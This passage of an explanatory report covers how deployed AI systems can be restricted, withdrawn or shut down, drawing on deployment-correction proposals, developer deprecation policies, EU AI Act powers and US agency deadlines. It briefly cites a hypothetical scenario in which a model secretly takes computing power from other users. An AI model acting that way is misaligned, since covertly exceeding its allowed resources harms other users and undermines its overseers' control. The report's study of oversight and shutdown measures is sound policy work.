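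It is more plausible for the economy as a whole. The Pentagon could at least order contractors to report where they used Anthropic's products, and Anthropic knew who its customers were. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a Chinese model. Developers also modify these models, rename them and build them into other products, so a company may depend on one without knowing it. The US government has had a similar problem with telephone networks. A 2020 law required American operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and some were still doing so five years later, partly because Congress had provided too little money. Software can be replaced without work on physical equipment, but companies must first find where they use it.

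The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as an alternative. This would limit how many important systems come to depend on Chinese models, and it would not require anyone to recall a model that has already been released. It would not make open-weight models easier to withdraw, because nobody could recall the American ones either.

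## What would make a deployed AI system easier to withdraw?

Preparing for a withdrawal helps only if somebody still controls the system, so it doesn't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. When somebody does have control, switching the system off can take only hours, as it did with Fable 5. Finding out who needs the system and giving them another way to work takes longer, but an owner can do much of that before anything goes wrong.

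### Restrictions short of a shutdown

A developer can restrict a dangerous model after release instead of leaving it alone or switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe a range of such restrictions. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and were mainly worried about catastrophes, but most of the measures also suit smaller failures.

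| What the developer restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block an account, or keep access only for approved customers |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts a customer can send in an hour |
| Features | Filter dangerous outputs, or stop customers training the model further |
| Uses | Ban the model from high-stakes work, or stop it browsing the web |
| Everything (shutdown) | Take the model off the market, cut the power to its servers, or destroy it |

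In one hypothetical scenario, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour. This makes software agents built on the model work much better, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again after several months, once it has identified the culprits and added safeguards. Most customers can keep working throughout, though more slowly.

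Under the stopping rule from the first section, withdrawing a system ends all of its harm but incurs the whole exit cost. Blocking one dangerous use might end most of the harm for a fraction of the exit cost, so a developer can justify it on weaker evidence. But an owner may use a partial restriction to put off a withdrawal it ought to make, as Australia's government did when it added a manual step to Robodebt.

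Most of the proposal concerns preparation before release. The developer works out what could go wrong, decides what evidence would trigger a response, and writes down who does what. If a model might help people make biological weapons, the trigger could be evidence that someone is using it to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff would then hold an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous model until they had fixed the problem. Some responses have to be automatic, such as a filter that must act before the user reads the answer, but others need human judgement because nobody can list every failure in advance.

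The developer would also agree with customers in critical fields on what they will use if it withdraws the model. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or people. After an incident, outside testers would help decide whether the developer could safely restore the model.

O'Brien and his co-authors support all this with analogies from cybersecurity, finance and nuclear power, which cannot show how well it would work for AI. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, did find that 15 of 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models while they run relied on technology already in commercial use. None of the 20 was adequate against a powerful state that ran the model itself. Ansari made the ratings alone, though a second person checked seven of them and agreed on five.

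Developers may still hesitate to use these tools. A company that restricts its model loses income and annoys customers, who may move to a less careful competitor.

### What developers had promised by 2026

Developers' published promises mostly concern planned retirements. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons.

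The company does not always seem to keep to these periods. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, which it had already removed from ChatGPT, would also disappear from its programming interface on 14 January 2027, along with GPT-4.1. That is three months' notice, although both appear to be generally available models. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI's list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period.

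Anthropic promises less notice but does more to make retirement reversible. Its *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so that it could bring one back. A developer that can undo a withdrawal has less reason to delay it. If the model itself is dangerous, however, a stored copy could be stolen, and O'Brien and his co-authors include destroying the model among their options.

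Customers can only stop using a model before it shuts down if they know where they use it. Anthropic lets them download a record of their usage by model and access key, and OpenAI's interface can report a model's shutdown date automatically. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it, which prevents new dependencies during that month.

These arrangements are sensible for moving customers from one model to the next, but they protect customers much less in an emergency. Fable 5's customers got no notice, so a business that relies on having 60 days or six months to move is preparing only for a planned withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback. OpenAI only advises customers not to use preview models for critical work unless they can move quickly.

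### What European law can order

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on withdrawing AI. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately if the provider has reason to think it breaks the rules. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, policing and public benefits. These systems must have a stop button or something similar. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if the system seems to endanger people's health, safety or rights.

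None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a deal to postpone them. The 2 August date still applies to the authorities' powers, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text.

| Provision | Who acts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant high-risk system (Article 20) | Provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
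| Restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a high-risk system whose formal faults persist (Article 83) | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Article 93) | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| Order corrections, restrictions, withdrawals or recalls of certain systems (Articles 75 to 75d) | The Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |

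Some of the powers in the table are of little use until the duties they enforce take effect. For instance, the faults covered by the European Commission's *Article 83* include missing technical documents and failure to register a high-risk system, but the law does not yet require either the documents or registration. In its original form, the Act also exempted most high-risk systems already in use unless their design changed significantly, so it left out the systems people had depended on longest. It gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

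The European Commission has more immediate power over general-purpose models. Its *Article 93* calls an order to withdraw a model a "request", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An amending regulation published on EUR-Lex gave the AI Office its powers in July 2026. With some exceptions, the Office alone supervises systems built by the company that made the underlying model, which would include most of the big chatbots. Before ruling that a company has broken the law, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. It may also accept binding promises from the company instead of making a ruling. Companies that disobey face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. That penalty alone may not persuade a company to comply if it earns most of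 its money from the system.

### What American agencies did by their deadline

The United States has no comparable law, but the White House has set rules for the government's own systems. In April 2025 its Office of Management and Budget gave agencies 365 days to bring "high-impact" uses of AI up to a minimum standard. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had to test these systems, assess and monitor their effects, train staff and offer people an appeal where appropriate. If a use fell short, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

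OMB's memo reversed the burden of proof that Robodebt's critics had faced, because an agency that can't show that its system meets the standard has to stop using it. But each agency judges its own compliance, and the memo has several exceptions. It exempts small, short pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

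FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the 3 April 2026 deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and reported on the safeguards for 90 others |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
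| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use, and had another running that did not meet all the requirements |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but had not finished the independent review |
| Homeland Security | Published no update until July |

Homeland Security then made several changes at once, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It retired the "Hurricane Score", which immigration officers had used since February 2019 to rate how likely people were to disappear while awaiting a decision on their cases, and a CV-screening tool that was only a few months old. It also changed the label of a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot" and deleted the information about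 the reader's safeguards.

The deadline may have ended some uses that would otherwise have continued, but agencies seldom explained their withdrawals, so outsiders can't tell which ones it caused. Relabelling a system is also much easier than withdrawing it.

Researchers will also have limited time to study these withdrawals, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list a retired use in only one more inventory. After that, agencies can leave it out, though researchers could still compare old inventories if those are preserved.

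The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers deactivation in its voluntary AI risk framework, first published in 2023. Under the framework, organisations should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, make somebody responsible for doing so, and have procedures for phasing systems out safely. However, intended use is a weak test for some of the worst historical cases. Robodebt, for example, raised debts from averaged incomes, as intended. A trigger based on harm or unlawfulness would have caught it much sooner.

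### What an owner needs before it can stop

Laws and policies can require an owner to stop using a system, but somebody must immediately take over its work. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts. He said "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents run unsupervised only with minimal privileges, on well-analysed and continuously monitored networks.

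Rojas was one official speaking mainly about IT, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans involved. Rojas's conditions sensibly limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not ensure that anyone can do its work if the agency has to switch it off. Staff who review an AI's output are also best placed to take over its work. An agency that cut the reviewers of a high-impact system could breach OMB's requirement for human oversight and have to discontinue the system just after losing the people who could replace it.

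The remaining staff also need practice, as the Finnish accountants who forgot a whole task show. An owner should therefore test a fallback by using it, for example by having staff process one day's cases without the system each quarter. A test can also reveal that the fallback has the same fault as the system. In another scenario from O'Brien and his co-authors, a model secretly takes computing power from other users, and its developer refuses to bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

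Contracts should settle the terms of leaving while the customer can still choose another supplier. OMB only advises agencies to consider terms that prevent lock-in to one vendor. A useful contract would also fix the price of running the system during a transition, since Fujitsu doubled its maintenance charge after the English health service ended its contract. Cheap introductory offers make exit terms easy to neglect. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the Trump administration's discount deals for AI with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered federal agencies in 2021, and warns that such offers are not really free.

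Developers, by contrast, need a contract that lets them restrict a model in an emergency. O'Brien and his co-authors suggest exempting such cases from availability guarantees, so that a developer is not under pressure to restart a dangerous model. The customer then bears more of the risk of a sudden shutdown, which is another reason to have a fallback.

Someone also has to keep a list of what depends on the system. O'Brien and his co-authors recommend recording who uses a model, how they reach it, who else holds a full copy and where it runs. An owner would also need to record which decisions rely on the model's output, because a usage log can show that an office sent 10,000 prompts but not whether anyone's benefits depended on the answers.

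Finally, one named person must have the authority to stop the system without a committee's approval. Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the firm's router. In the scenario where the model takes computing power, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the night team follows a written plan and shuts the model down. O'Brien and his co-authors also mention the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

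OMB requires an official to sign for the risk of each high-impact use, so at least one person is identifiably responsible. But that official has approved the system and may be reluctant to call it a mistake, so an agency would do better if someone else could also stop it.

### When does a fallback pay for itself?

All of this costs money, and the invented example from the first section can show when that money is worth spending. With an exit cost of 30, keeping the failing system for five years was worth −15 and withdrawing it was worth −20, so the owner kept it.

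Suppose that in the five years before the failure, the owner had spent 1 a year on a fallback, and that this cut the exit cost to 15. Withdrawing would then be worth 5 × 2 − 15 = −5. The fallback improves the outcome by 10 if the system fails, but the owner pays 5 for it either way. If p is the chance of failure, the fallback is worth buying when

10p > 5, or p > 1/2.

Few people would buy a system they thought more likely to fail than succeed, so on these figures most owners should do without a fallback. But the calculation is for an owner who can keep a failing system running. Suppose instead that a court orders the owner to stop, and that stopping takes two years without a fallback but no time with one. In each of those two years, the system brings in 10, costs 4 and does 9 of harm to other people. After that, the alternative is worth 2 a year for three years.

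| If the system fails | Without a fallback | With a fallback | The fallback pays if the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner may keep the system and counts all harm | −15 | −5 | 50% |
| Court orders a stop, owner ignores harm to others | 2 × 6 + 3 × 2 − 30 = −12 | −5 | 71% |
| Court orders a stop, owner counts harm to others | 2 × (−3) + 3 × 2 − 30 = −30 | −5 | 20% |

The delay adds 18 of harm to other people, and counting that harm lowers the chance of failure at which a fallback is worth buying from 71% to 20%. Between those two figures, the fallback is worth having for society but not for the owner, who will not buy it unless forced to. An owner that ignores the harm and expects no court order would not pay for a fallback at any chance of failure, because it values keeping the system at +30.

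That is an argument for requiring fallbacks where failures hurt outsiders and withdrawing the system is slow, as with payroll or benefits, but not where people can easily take back the work, as with McDonald's drive-through software.

The figures also hold only if the fallback works. If it has a 50% chance of working, its expected gain in the first row falls from 10 to 5, and it would break even only if the system were certain to fail. An untested fallback may therefore be worse than none, because the owner pays for it every year and takes more risks believing it is there.

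### The case against easy withdrawal

A fallback that nobody uses is an obvious target for budget cuts. It also needs skilled people to spend time on work a machine already does, and they may leave for more interesting jobs. The case for keeping the fallback is weakest after the system has run well for years, when staff have also forgotten the most about working without it. An owner could reduce the cost by keeping only enough people for urgent cases. Canada could not have processed every pay change by hand in 2016, but a reserve of experienced advisers could have first helped employees who had not been paid at all.

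Making an AI system easier to stop also makes it easier to stop for bad reasons. A government could use a recall power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has accused the Pentagon of similar retaliation. A disgruntled employee or an attacker could misuse an emergency switch. Automatic triggers can also fire by mistake, and one that does so on one day in 200 will cause nearly two needless shutdowns a year. Staff may respond by ignoring it or turning it off. O'Brien and his co-authors suggest a low threshold for mild restrictions and a high one for a shutdown.

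Safeguards against misuse of the power to order a withdrawal take time. The AI Office's procedure gives a company a fair hearing, but a dangerous model could do a lot of damage before the procedure ends. The American order against Fable 5 took effect in an evening. A law could allow a quick suspension that expires after a few weeks unless the authority proves its case. That would limit the harm from a wrongful order, though even a suspension of a few weeks can drive customers away for good.

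Sudden withdrawal can hurt the people who rely on a system. One tool Homeland Security retired in 2026 helped the Coast Guard detect people in distress in the water. If the tool worked and nothing replaced it, switching it off could lead to deaths. O'Brien and his co-authors propose letting a developer keep a model running for safety-critical customers while cutting off everyone else, but they admit that this is not always possible. In one of their scenarios, the developer cuts off those customers too, because attackers could break into their accounts.

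Withdrawing one model may not reduce the danger if its users switch to a less safe one. If a developer shuts down a model with good safeguards, some of its users could move to a competitor's model with fewer safeguards, or to an open-weight model that nobody can restrict. This is a stronger argument for developers to coordinate than for any one of them to leave a dangerous model running.

The ability to withdraw a system might also encourage people to deploy it too early. O'Brien and his co-authors worry that competition will lead developers to play down risks before release and rely on fixing problems afterwards. They also doubt that a fallback is enough in every field. For decisions to launch nuclear weapons, for example, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than planning what to do when it fails.
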